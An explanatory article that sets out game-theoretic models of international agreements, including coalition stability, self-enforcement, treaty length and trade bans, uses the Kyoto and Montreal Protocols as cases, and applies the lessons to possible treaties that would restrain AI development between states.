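# Game-theoretic models of international coordination on AI safety, compared with climate agreements

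## The coordination problem and the games used to describe it

Game-theoretic models of international coordination are simplified mathematical descriptions of a common problem in which several governments would all gain from restraint, but each decides for itself whether to practise it. Economists have built such models for climate agreements since the early 1990s. Researchers in AI governance, the field that studies how states and companies might manage the risks of AI, now ask similar questions about agreements to limit or slow the development of dangerous AI systems.

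A climate agreement asks its parties to emit less greenhouse gas than they otherwise would. These gases mix in the atmosphere, so the warming a country suffers depends on the world's total emissions and hardly at all on where they came from. The terms of an AI agreement are less settled. It might cap the computing power used to train one system, forbid some kinds of system outright, or delay them until their developers can show that they remain under control. Under any of these, a state gives up some military or commercial advantage, at least for a time, in return for a lower risk of accidents, misuse or loss of control whose effects would spread beyond the country that caused them. AI restraint also has no agreed unit, so it cannot be added up across countries the way tonnes of carbon dioxide can.

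### Joining, checking and binding

Free-riding means benefiting from others' restraint without doing one's share. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues write in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a country or company may spend too little on AI safety because it expects to benefit from what others spend. The most obvious way for a country to free-ride on a treaty is to stay out of it. But Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that free-riding can persist even when every country with a stake signs, because the parties have set their obligations so low that nobody minds meeting them. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that a treaty has solved the problem.

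A state that has joined an agreement may still cheat, and the other members rely on verification to detect it. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, gives two reasons why compliance can be harder to secure than membership. A government joins once but decides every day whether to comply. A cheat can also expect the other members to keep their promises until they detect the breach, so slow detection makes cheating more attractive. Some policies are also hard to inspect. Harstad cites the economists Golombek and Hoel, who doubted that any country or agency could verify all of another country's research and development policy. Climate treaties have mostly avoided that difficulty by capping emissions and leaving technology policy to each government. An AI agreement could not avoid it as easily, since research and development is a large part of what it would restrain.

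Even if a state joins in good faith and everyone can see it comply, its partners know that it may want to leave in five years. This is the commitment problem. A state cannot bind its own later conduct, which makes its present promises less credible. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* models two countries that each promise to match some portion of the other's emission cuts. The promises lead both to cut more, but if both are free to take them back, the first stage of the game becomes "cheap talk" and emissions return to their original level. International law helps a little. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. But as Barrett notes, a state that gives due notice of withdrawal is released from the duty to comply.

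The three problems interact. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) argues that a member that cheats can do no more harm than it would by leaving. A punishment that deters states from leaving will therefore also deter them from cheating, and compliance comes "free of charge". This result depends on the other parties being able to see the breach and respond to it. Where they cannot, verification is a separate problem.

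### Three games for the same two states

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants an outcome, all things considered. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. One can look for equilibria in a small two-player game by putting the payoffs in a table and marking each player's best reply to each choice the other could make. Any cell in which both players are making their best reply is an equilibrium.

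Each game below has two states, A and B, which can either restrain themselves (by cutting emissions or holding back a dangerous AI system) or proceed. In the tables, payoffs run from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and A's payoff comes first.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B proceeds |
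|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by proceeding, so A proceeds. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by proceeding, so A still proceeds. B faces the same payoffs. The only equilibrium is therefore the bottom right cell, where both proceed and each gets 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Better communication does not help, because each state would break a promise to restrain whether or not it believed the other's.

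*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of scenarios for testing how AI models choose in such games, includes a military version. A defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival faces the same choice. If both accept limits, they stay roughly equal in strength. If the minister accelerates alone, his or her country gains a decisive advantage in the air, while accepting limits alone is the minister's worst outcome. If both accelerate, the resulting arms race leaves both worse off than joint limits would have.

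Exchanging the 3 and the 4 makes joint restraint better than proceeding alone. The result is an assurance game, in which each player wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* retells. Two hunters can catch a deer only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer a share of the deer, but a hunter who waits for it while her partner chases a hare gets nothing.

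| Assurance game | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A proceeds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A now prefers to restrain (4 against 3). If B proceeds, A prefers to proceed (2 against 1). The same holds for B, so there are two equilibria, joint restraint and joint pursuit, and both states prefer the first. They may still fail to reach it if either doubts that the other will restrain. Suppose the numbers measure the strength of A's preferences, and let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. Restraining is then worth 4p + (1 − p) to A, and proceeding is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). The two are equal at p = ½. Below that, A proceeds, even though it likes joint restraint best. Evidence about B's intentions, which was useless in the prisoner's dilemma, can therefore decide the outcome here. Climate change itself may have this form if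 catastrophe lies beyond a known threshold. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes how a large emitter confident that enough others will cut has reason to cut too, because its own cuts then help to prevent the disaster.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. It is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of 1 and 2 swapped, so the worst outcome is for both to proceed.

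| Chicken | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A proceeds** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A does better to proceed if B restrains (4 against 3) and to restrain if B proceeds (2 against 1). The two equilibria are the outcomes in which one state proceeds and the other restrains, and each state prefers the one in which it proceeds. A state can therefore gain by convincingly committing to proceed, because its rival's best response is then to restrain.

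In another equilibrium, both states choose at random whether to show restraint. With these payoffs, each shows restraint half the time, so they collide one time in four. If each state's payoff from a collision is −10 instead of 1, each shows restraint twelve times in thirteen, and they collide one time in 169. Making a collision worse therefore makes it less likely, but never eliminates the risk.

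The three tables differ only in how each state ranks a pair of outcomes, and a verbal description seldom specifies that ranking. Cobben and colleagues had an AI model match 604 recorded AI risks involving several actors to six standard games. Each risk fitted three of them on average, though the instructions told the model to be generous. Writers on AI disagree about which game a race between states resembles, and settling the question requires looking at the payoffs.

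### Public goods and how contributions add up

A treaty usually has more than two parties, and they often supply a public good. Nobody can be excluded from a public good, and one person's use leaves no less of it for others. *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a Resources commentary on the climate talks in Bali, uses the textbook example of national defence. People who benefit whether or not they pay have little reason to pay. Governments solve this problem domestically by taxing everyone.

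Barrett extends the prisoner's dilemma to many countries. If z countries cooperate, each defector gets bz and each cooperator gets dz − c, where c is the cost of cooperating, and b and d are the benefits that a defector and a cooperator get from each cooperating country. With ten countries, b and d both equal to 1, and c equal to 4, each country gets 6 if all cooperate. If one defects, it gets 9 and the other nine get 5 each. Every country has the same incentive to defect, and if they all do, each gets 0.

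These formulas assume that contributions add together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, noted that economists had traditionally made this assumption, but that other rules also matter in practice. Under the sum rule, every contribution counts, as when neighbours chip in for a street party. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets, so one careless tenant can leave a whole block of flats unlocked. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution matters, as when a house is on fire and one neighbour's call to the fire brigade is enough. The commentary in Resources gives a global example of each. Climate protection depends on the sum of countries' emission cuts. The eradication of smallpox depended on the weakest link, which in 1977 was Somalia, where the last endemic case occurred. Deflecting an asteroid would take a single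 best effort, and one country would have reason to pay for it alone.

The rule for combining contributions can change the game even when costs and benefits stay the same. Suppose full protection is worth 4 to each of two states, and contributing costs a state 3. One contribution provides half the protection under the sum rule, none under the weakest-link rule, and all of it under the best-shot rule.

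| Payoff to A | Both contribute | Only A contributes | Only B contributes | Neither contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum** | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Weakest link** | 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Best shot** | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The sum row is a prisoner's dilemma because A does better by not contributing, whatever B does. In the weakest-link row, A wants to contribute if B does and not otherwise, as in the assurance game. The best-shot row is close to chicken, since A wants to contribute only if B will not. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, therefore expected the least free-riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and their experimental results matched.

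A game with little free-riding can still end badly. Caparrós and Finus (2020), in *The Corona-Pandemic*, report weakest-link experiments in which each player picks a number from 1 to 7. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130 points. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 earns 10, and picking 1 guarantees 70. Any number is an equilibrium if everyone picks it, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. Yet over repeated rounds the average choice fell below 2. They attribute this to players allowing for one another's mistakes. If each of ten other players has a 5 per cent chance of making a mistake, the chance that none of them does is only about 60 per cent.

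AI safety has elements of all three kinds of problem, according to Blomquist and colleagues. Shared standards for assessing safety need contributions from many countries. Unsafe development in any one place could endanger everyone, which is a weakest-link problem. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that software behaves as specified, would be a best shot if its discoverer shared it. But the same paper warns that safety advances can also make systems more capable, and a state may not want to share those advances with a rival.

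### Why a treaty has to enforce itself

Where the law allows it, two firms can escape a prisoner's dilemma by signing a contract that a court can enforce. States have no such court. The International Court of Justice can pressure a government, but Barrett finds no institution with the power to make governments comply for the good of all.

Governments have sometimes avoided this problem by dividing up a resource they used to share, which they cannot do with the atmosphere. Iceland, for example, extended its claim to the surrounding fishing grounds from four miles in 1930 to 200 miles in 1975, and could then keep foreign boats out and manage the fish itself.

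With no higher authority to compel them, countries can rely only on self-enforcing agreements, which each party finds it worthwhile to join and keep. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) treats the absence of a third-party enforcer as the essential feature of environmental treaties. His 1998 paper turns this into a test that a treaty passes only if no country can gain by staying out and no party can gain by failing to carry it out. If the treaty relies on a threat of punishment, the punishers must want to carry out the threat when the time comes.

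That last condition is harder to meet than it looks. In the ten-country example, the other nine could threaten to stop cooperating altogether if one dropped out. The defector's payoff would fall from 9 to 0, which is enough to deter it, but the payoff of each of the other nine would also fall, from 5 to 0. They would do better to overlook the defection, and a government thinking of dropping out can predict this. Barrett concluded that climate negotiators should ask what kind of agreement they could enforce before bargaining over who cuts how much.

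## The Kyoto Protocol and the theory of small coalitions

The governments that negotiated the Kyoto Protocol settled their emission targets in December 1997 and left most of the rules on compliance for later talks. According to the European Commission, the protocol was the world's only legally binding instrument for cutting greenhouse gases until the Paris Agreement of 2015. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to an average of 5 per cent below the 1990 level in a first commitment period, 2008 to 2012. Developing countries could join without accepting a cap. The European Union promised a joint cut of 8 per cent for its then fifteen members and divided the cut among them, so that Germany had to cut by 21 per cent while Portugal could emit 27 per cent more.

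Most countries could therefore join without limiting their emissions, and 192 parties ratified. By Harstad's count, only 37 countries committed to limits (other counts run from 35 to 41). The United States never became a party. Canada did, but found its target costly to meet and withdrew in 2011. The online encyclopedia Surf Wiki lists the United States, Canada, Andorra and South Sudan as the only UN members outside the protocol in 2022. A second commitment period, from 2013 to 2020, had 34 participating countries according to AirClim's *The Kyoto Protocol was not a failure* (2024), a briefing from an environmental organisation. Russia, Ukraine and Belarus did not take part. Even the EU was slow to ratify the second period. The European Commission's *EU to conclude ratification for second Kyoto Protocol commitment period* (2017) appeared almost five years after it had begun.

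Estimates of the share of world emissions that Kyoto covered vary by year and source. AirClim reports that the first-period countries produced 38 per cent of emissions in 1997. An EU briefing published by EUbusiness before the second period put the share at 30 per cent, with a fall expected. The European Commission now puts it at about 18 per cent. AirClim also reports that emissions from developing countries rose by 150 per cent between 1990 and 2020, which pushed the global total up by half.

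The countries that stayed in the protocol mostly did what they had promised. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) examines the final data for the 36 countries that took full part in the first period. Nine of them emitted more than their caps allowed and covered the difference through the protocol's "flexibility mechanisms", which let countries trade carbon units. After those trades, every country with a target complied. In the second period, emissions in the developed countries that had ratified averaged 17 per cent below 1990 levels, according to UN Climate Change's *Kyoto Protocol Paves the Way for Greater Ambition under Paris Agreement* (2023). The treaty did not cause all of this reduction, since emissions also fell steeply in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, which did not take part in the second period.

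Kyoto's problem was membership more than compliance, as one would expect from Barrett's 1998 paper. Canada's withdrawal also fits his argument, because a government that finds its target too expensive doesn't need to cheat if it can leave.

### Why the treaty stops at three

Economists modeled the membership problem before the Kyoto Protocol existed. Carraro and Siniscalco (1991), in *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment*, and Barrett (1994) adapted the model from research on cartels. Firms in a cartel limit output to keep the price high, but each would rather be outside the cartel, selling as much as it likes at that price. Similarly, countries in a climate treaty limit emissions, but each would rather be outside the treaty, emitting as much as it likes while benefiting from the others' cuts.

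The model has two stages. Each country first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

The model has n identical countries. If a country abates q and the world as a whole abates Q, the country's payoff is bQ − (c/2)q², where b is each country's gain from a unit of abatement anywhere in the world and c sets how fast the cost of abatement rises. (These are not the b and c of Barrett's prisoner's dilemma.) A country outside the coalition abates until the cost of one more unit equals its own gain, which happens when cq = b, so it abates b/c. The m members of the coalition also count the benefit to one another, so they continue until cq = mb, and each abates mb/c.

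Now let one member leave. Its own abatement drops from mb/c to b/c, a fall of (m − 1)b/c. The other m − 1 members have one country fewer to consider, so each of them eases off by b/c, which comes to another (m − 1)b/c. World abatement falls by 2(m − 1)b/c in all, and the leaver loses b for every unit of that. Against this, its own abatement bill shrinks by (m² − 1)b²/2c. It has no reason to leave as long as the saving is no bigger than the loss:

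(m² − 1)/2 ≤ 2(m − 1), which rearranges to (m − 1)(m − 3) ≤ 0.

No m above 3 satisfies this condition. The terms b and c cancel and n does not appear, so at most three countries sign, regardless of how severe climate damage is or how many countries there are.

With ten countries and b = c = 1, the numbers are as follows.

| Members | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Payoff to a member that leaves |
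|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

A member of the three-country treaty gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave. A two-country treaty is also stable, because a third country would get 11.5 whether it joined or not. A fourth country would get 14 by signing and 15.5 by staying out. The three-country treaty raises total abatement from 10 to 16, compared with 100 under full cooperation. It raises the combined payoff of the ten countries by 48, and the seven non-members get 42 of that. In a treaty of all ten, each country gets 50, but a country that left would get 81.5, because the other nine would still abate nine units each.

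Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, show why countries have less reason to join a larger coalition by splitting a newcomer's decision into two steps. First, the newcomer raises its abatement to the level of the existing members, usually at a net loss. Then all the members, who now have one more country to consider, raise their abatement further, and the newcomer benefits. In the ten-country example, the newcomer always gains 0.5 from the second step, but its net loss from the first is zero for the second member, 0.5 for the third, 2 for the fourth and 32 for the tenth.

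Real environmental treaties are much larger than the model predicts. Harstad's lecture notes, *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, give their average size as 25 countries. The economists Kolstad and Toman named this mismatch the "Paradox of International Agreements". Kyoto, with 37 committed countries, also looks like a counterexample, but an imperfect one. Signatories in the model make the deep cuts that are best for them jointly, and Kyoto's 5 per cent was probably nowhere near that. A treaty with shallower targets can keep more members, a trade-off that matters more for the Paris Agreement. The 37 countries also did not all decide separately. Harstad points out that an EU country cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the other EU countries have joined. If the EU counts as one player, the participants in the second period were the EU, some other European countries and Australia.

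### Larger coalitions and what they achieve

The limit of three signatories depends on the form of the payoffs. Barrett's 1994 paper also found conditions under which many countries sign, but the treaty then tends to have little to achieve.

A later example of Barrett's, which Karp and Simon retell, shows why. Each of ten countries can abate up to one unit. A unit is worth 1 to every country and costs k to the country that supplies it, with k between 1 and 10. Signatories will abate only if there are at least k of them, since otherwise a unit costs the group more than the group gains. The smallest coalition that meets this threshold is stable because, if one member leaves, the rest stop abating and the leaver loses too. Any larger coalition is unstable because one member can leave and the others will still abate.

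If k is 2.5, three countries sign and produce a gain of 22.5 for the world, compared with 75 under full cooperation. If k is 8.5, nine countries sign and produce a gain of 13.5 out of a possible 15. The second treaty does less good even though almost every country signs it. Cheaper abatement can therefore shrink a treaty. Barrett's 1998 paper states the more general result that a treaty of about 200 countries can be self-enforcing only when the gains from cooperation are small.

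Researchers disputed for some time how far this holds. In Barrett's 1994 model, the signatories choose their cuts first and the outsiders respond. He found by simulation that anything from two countries to all of them might sign. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) recount in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* that Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2006), using quadratic benefits and costs, never got more than four signatories. Rubio and Ulph (2006) attributed the difference to the constraint that a country's emissions cannot fall below zero. When they imposed it explicitly, they reproduced both Barrett's large coalitions and his finding that such coalitions achieve little.

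Karp and Simon instead examine the shape of the cost curve. They prove that the limit of three holds whenever the benefit of abatement is linear, each country would abate something on its own, and marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rises at a steady or increasing rate. But with more than one technology, marginal cost often rises in steps. Once the benefit of a further cut passes the point at which replacing coal with gas or solar power pays, a country can cut a great deal more at roughly the same cost per unit. One extra signatory may be enough to carry the coalition past that point, and every member then cuts much more, which makes joining far more valuable to the newcomer. A treaty of any size can therefore be stable, even when there is a great deal to gain from cooperation. Karp and Simon take this as a reason to doubt that a successful treaty must punish outsiders. However, they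 show only that such treaties are possible. The step has to fall in the right place for the coalition in question, and they do not show that it does in the world's actual cost curves.

Larger coalitions can also be stable if countries have foresight. In the basic model, a country that leaves assumes that everyone else will stay. Suppose instead that countries can leave but not return, and that each works out who else would leave if it did. A coalition of four is unstable, so if one of five members leaves, a second will follow and three will remain. The first to leave would then get a payoff of 15.5, compared with 17.5 if it had stayed, so all five stay. By the same reasoning, a coalition of eight of the ten countries is stable, which brings total abatement to 66. Harstad, drawing on work by Ray and Vohra, gives the full sequence of stable sizes as 3, 5, 8, 13 and 20.

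Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasts the small-coalition school with optimists who expect every country to sign. Grabisch and colleagues explain that the optimists assume the treaty would collapse if any country left, so leaving would be pointless. This resembles the threat in Barrett's prisoner's dilemma that nine countries would stop cooperating to punish a tenth. Both threats have the same weakness, because the countries carrying them out would hurt themselves.

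The paper by Grabisch and colleagues combines elements of both schools. Countries join or leave a treaty one at a time, and are more likely to make a move the more they would gain from it. In the paper's example, three countries suffer from pollution and a fourth does not. The process always ends with only two of the vulnerable countries in a treaty. Emissions are then 14.4, compared with 15.7 with no treaty and 11.25 if all four had joined. The paper then adds a penalty for leaving, in money or reputation. The unaffected country would gain 1.424 by leaving the four-country treaty, which is the most any country could gain by leaving any treaty, so a penalty of that size makes the full treaty stable.

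Although the full treaty is stable, the process reaches it only 19 per cent of the time under the paper's probabilities, on paths where the unaffected country moves first. On every other path it stops at two members. An exit cost keeps members in but does nothing to attract a country that is doing well outside. The paper also proposes to pay each country what it added to the group's total payoff when it joined. On the paths that lead to full cooperation, the unaffected country would then receive 4.5, the same as it would have had on its own, instead of the 3.08 it gets without the transfer.

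The 1993 version of Carraro and Siniscalco's paper shows that coalition members can use side payments, funded from their own gains, to bring in other countries, possibly all of them, but only with some form of commitment. In the ten-country example, the fourth country needs 1.5 to make signing worthwhile. Its arrival is worth 2.5 to each of the three existing members, so they can pay it 0.5 each, which leaves each of them with 13.5. But any of the three could now get 15.5 by leaving. The bargain works only if they can bind themselves to stay, and the lack of such commitment was the original problem. Trade penalties on outsiders, the remedy that climate clubs rely on, directly reduce the payoff from free-riding.

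### Short agreements and the hold-up problem

Signatories also have to decide how long their promises should last. Kyoto's first commitment period ran for five years. The parties argued over whether the second should run for five or eight years and settled on eight.

A short period lets governments revise the terms as they learn more, but it can discourage investment in clean technology, which climate treaties leave to each government. Suppose a country could spend 6 on wind farms that would save it 10 under the next treaty. When talks reopen, its partners see that it can now cut emissions cheaply, and they press it to cut more. If they capture half of the saving, the country keeps only 5 after spending 6, so it expects a loss and does not build. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Harstad cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders who wanted concessions complained that countries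 like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

Harstad shows that short agreements can even leave every country worse off than no agreement. Governments that expect a deal also expect less warming, so they see less need for clean technology and arrive at the talks with less of it. The damage is greatest when equipment lasts a long time and many countries are involved. Once countries have underinvested, they still gain by signing, which makes it hard for them to commit in advance to rejecting short agreements.

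Longer periods encourage investment, because a country whose cap is fixed for decades keeps the savings from its wind farms. The incentive to invest weakens again as the end of the period approaches, and Harstad finds that the caps should then be tighter to keep investment up. But nobody knows what the right caps will be in thirty years, and the greater that uncertainty, the shorter the best agreement. Governments could also leave the old caps in force until they agree on new ones. A country that had neglected to invest would then negotiate from a weak position, because it would struggle to meet the old caps.

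The hold-up problem can also make a treaty larger. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2012, journal version 2016), Battaglini and Harstad let the signatories choose the length of their agreement after they know who has joined. If every expected country has joined, they sign a long agreement to avoid the hold-up problem. If one is missing, they may prefer a short agreement so that it can join the next one. They invest little during the short agreement and emit more later, which harms the absentee as well as the members and so makes free-riding less attractive. Unlike a threat of general collapse, this threat is credible, because the remaining members choose the short agreement for their own benefit.

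The condition for a member to stay in is χ(m − 3) ≤ δ(m − 1), where δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that countries give to the next period, and χ measures how steeply the cost of clean technology rises relative to the cost of using less energy. If countries care nothing for the future, δ is zero and the limit is three, as before. With δ at 0.9, the limit is still three when χ is 3, but it rises to six when χ is 1.5 and to 21 when χ is 1. The remaining members must also want to wait for the absent country. In a very large coalition, one missing country matters little, so they might prefer to sign a long agreement without it. In these three cases they would wait.

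Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) show that the argument depends heavily on clean technology being slow to build. They add a second clean technology that countries can install quickly, and in which they do not underinvest when a treaty is about to expire. If this technology is cheap enough, a short agreement does little harm, so the threat of one no longer persuades countries to join, and coalitions stay small. Kyoto is not a very good test of the idea. Harstad advises governments in his lecture notes to settle an agreement's length only once they know who is in, but Kyoto's text fixed the years 2008 to 2012 before any country had ratified. The others therefore could not shorten the period when the United States stayed out.

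### Two or three AI powers

A limit of three members is a serious problem for a treaty that needs nearly every country, but it would not prevent a treaty between two. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how devices built into AI chips could support agreements, models the AI race as primarily between two major states or blocs. If abatement stands for restraint in AI development, and b = c = 1 as before, two states get 1.5 each without a treaty and 2 each with one. If either leaves, it has no remaining members to free-ride on, and both return to 1.5. With three states, full cooperation gives each 4.5, and a state that left would also get 4.5, so the treaty barely holds. A fourth state with dangerous AI of its own would stay out.

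The calculation assumes that states comply with the treaties they sign. It also assigns no benefit to being ahead of other states, which may be acceptable for emissions but is hard to accept for a technology with military uses. Suppose each of two states also gains one unit of payoff for every unit by which the other's restraint exceeds its own, and loses one for every unit by which its own restraint exceeds the other's. Without a treaty, neither state now restrains itself at all, and both get 0. A treaty still gives each state 2, because they restrain themselves equally and neither is ahead. Rivalry therefore makes a binding treaty more valuable.

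Rivalry also makes the treaty much more tempting to break. In the climate version, a state that signs but then acts only in its own interest, while its partner complies, gets 2.5 instead of 2, and the partner gets 1. With rivalry added, the state that cheats gets 4 and its partner gets −2. Having only two players solves the membership problem but not the compliance problem, which Kyoto's members managed fairly well. The example also treats the two states as equals, but a state that expects to win the race will compare the treaty with winning rather than with a tie.

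The paper on hardware guarantees takes a similar view of the danger and looks for the kind of agreement under which defecting first would least improve a party's chance of winning the race. It adds that a treaty that does more to prevent catastrophe is more stable, because a defector has more to lose. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic about cooperation on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If building it would be a disaster for whoever got there first, a state would gain nothing by cheating and would hold back given even limited trust that others were doing the same. On this view, the treaty would seldom need enforcing. But the argument holds only if each government believes in the danger and believes that its rival does too. A government that thinks it can control such a system will still see an advantage in cheating.

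The lessons about the length of agreements apply less well to AI. If one of two states refuses to sign, no coalition remains to threaten it with a short agreement. A state waiting for an AI agreement to expire may also do something worse than underinvest in wind farms. It may build up compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI systems run on), which would leave it ready for a breakout, a sudden advance by a party that had agreed to restraint. Harstad describes a similar problem in climate policy, where investment in drilling equipment increases the temptation to emit, so a self-enforcing treaty may need to limit the equipment as well as the emissions.

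## The Montreal Protocol and why nearly every country joined

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, adopted ten years before the Kyoto Protocol, faced a similar membership problem. Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy this ozone no matter which country releases them. Each country therefore had reason to let the others give up CFCs, but every country eventually joined.

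Governments began with the Vienna Convention of March 1985, a framework agreement that required no direct action. It did oblige states to cooperate in working out later measures, as the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* recounts. Later that year a British team reported a huge seasonal thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. The readings were so extreme that the team first suspected its instruments. NASA then found the same thinning in its archived satellite data, where quality-control software had flagged the readings as errors. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), industry resistance collapsed within two years.

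As adopted in September 1987, the protocol covered five CFCs and three halons (gases used in fire extinguishers). Countries that made CFCs had to cut production in stages to half its 1986 level, with some extra allowance for supplying developing countries. The parties later tightened these limits and added more substances. The amended text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* has separate articles on the pesticide methyl bromide and on two families of CFC substitutes. Mavroidis and Tarr, in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, count 46 countries at the start and call the protocol the first environmental treaty in UN history to achieve universal ratification.

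The treaty has largely achieved its aims. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances by the time of the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022. Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* from WMO, the UN's weather agency. The 2022 assessment projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

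The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor measure of the treaty's effect, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). In 2026, an unusually powerful polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring. Even so, NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak.

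The protocol has also had failures. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* describes a delayed phase-out of methyl bromide and an unexpected rise in emissions of some regulated chemicals. The treaty also exempts substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators expected only 0.5 per cent to escape and production to decline. New research reported by Down To Earth puts the escape rate at about 3.6 per cent and finds that this use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, these emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years.

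### Why the large producers wanted a treaty

The United States, one of the largest producers, had reason to cut CFCs on its own. In the late 1980s its Environmental Protection Agency calculated that the cuts would prevent enough American deaths from skin cancer to repay their cost many times over, even if no other country followed. Ultraviolet light also causes cataracts, weakens the immune system and damages crops, as *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) points out. A country that gains 5 from cuts that cost it 4 will make them whatever the others do, so it is not in a prisoner's dilemma. It still gains from a treaty, because other countries' emissions harm it too.

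Substitutes kept down the cost of phasing out CFCs, and chemical companies could sell other products instead, often the substitutes themselves. *The success and failure of the Montreal Protocol* contrasts them with fossil fuel companies, which resist much harder because they would have almost nothing left to sell. The parties later restricted two groups of substitutes, HCFCs because they deplete ozone, though less than CFCs do, and HFCs because they are greenhouse gases. WMO counts 164 parties to the amendment on HFCs and expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century.

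### How a trade ban can tip a treaty

Article 4 of the protocol gave small countries with little production a separate reason to join. It restricts trade in controlled substances between parties and non-parties, so a country that stayed out would find it harder to keep buying CFCs, or to build a factory and export them.

Barrett argues that although supplying the public good is still a prisoner's dilemma, a trade ban makes the decision to join resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what the others are doing.

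In the ten-country example, cutting emissions costs a country 4 and gives each of the ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. Suppose every pair of countries also trades in CFCs and products that contain them, and this trade is worth 1 to each partner. If k other countries have joined and there is no trade ban, a country that stays out gets k from their cuts and 9 from trade. Joining would give it 1 more from its own cut but cost it 4, so it would always be 3 worse off.

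Under a trade ban, members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If k other countries have joined, a country that joins gets k + 1 from the cuts and k from trade, and loses 4 by making its own cuts, for a total of 2k − 3. A country that stays out gets k from the cuts and 9 − k from trade, for a total of 9 regardless of k.

| Other countries inside | No ban: join | No ban: stay out | Ban: join | Ban: stay out |
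|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −3 | 9 |
| 5 | 11 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| 6 | 12 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 13 | 16 | 11 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 9 |

If six other countries have joined, joining and staying out have the same payoff. With more than six, joining is better, and its advantage grows with each new member. A treaty of seven will therefore attract the other three countries, while a treaty of five will lose its members. The game has two stable outcomes. Either nobody joins and each country gets 9, or everybody joins and each gets 15. The ban lowers the payoff from staying out but doesn't change the cost of cutting.

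The trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it. While three countries remain outside, the seven members get 9 each with the ban and would get 12 without it, so an outsider might expect them to back down. But if members cut production and keep trading with outsiders, production can move to the outsiders. This trade leakage undermines a country that cuts production alone, but Barrett argues that it made the Montreal ban credible. Suppose leakage would undo four of the seven members' cuts. Each member would then gain 3 by trading with the outsiders and lose 4 from the extra pollution, so the members would keep the ban for their own sake.

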